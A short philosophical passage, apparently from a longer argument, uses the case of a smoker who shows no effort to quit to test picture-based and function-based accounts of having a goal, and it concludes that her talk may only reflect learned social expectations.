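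The third smoker does nothing to quit, feels no regret and takes no interest in treatments. When the drug removes her craving, she goes on buying cigarettes out of indifference. She may still have a clear picture of herself as a non-smoker, and perhaps a brain state whose function is to get her to quit. She could therefore have the goal according to the accounts based on pictures and functions. But the goal would explain only what she says, and a simpler explanation is that she has learned what people like to hear.
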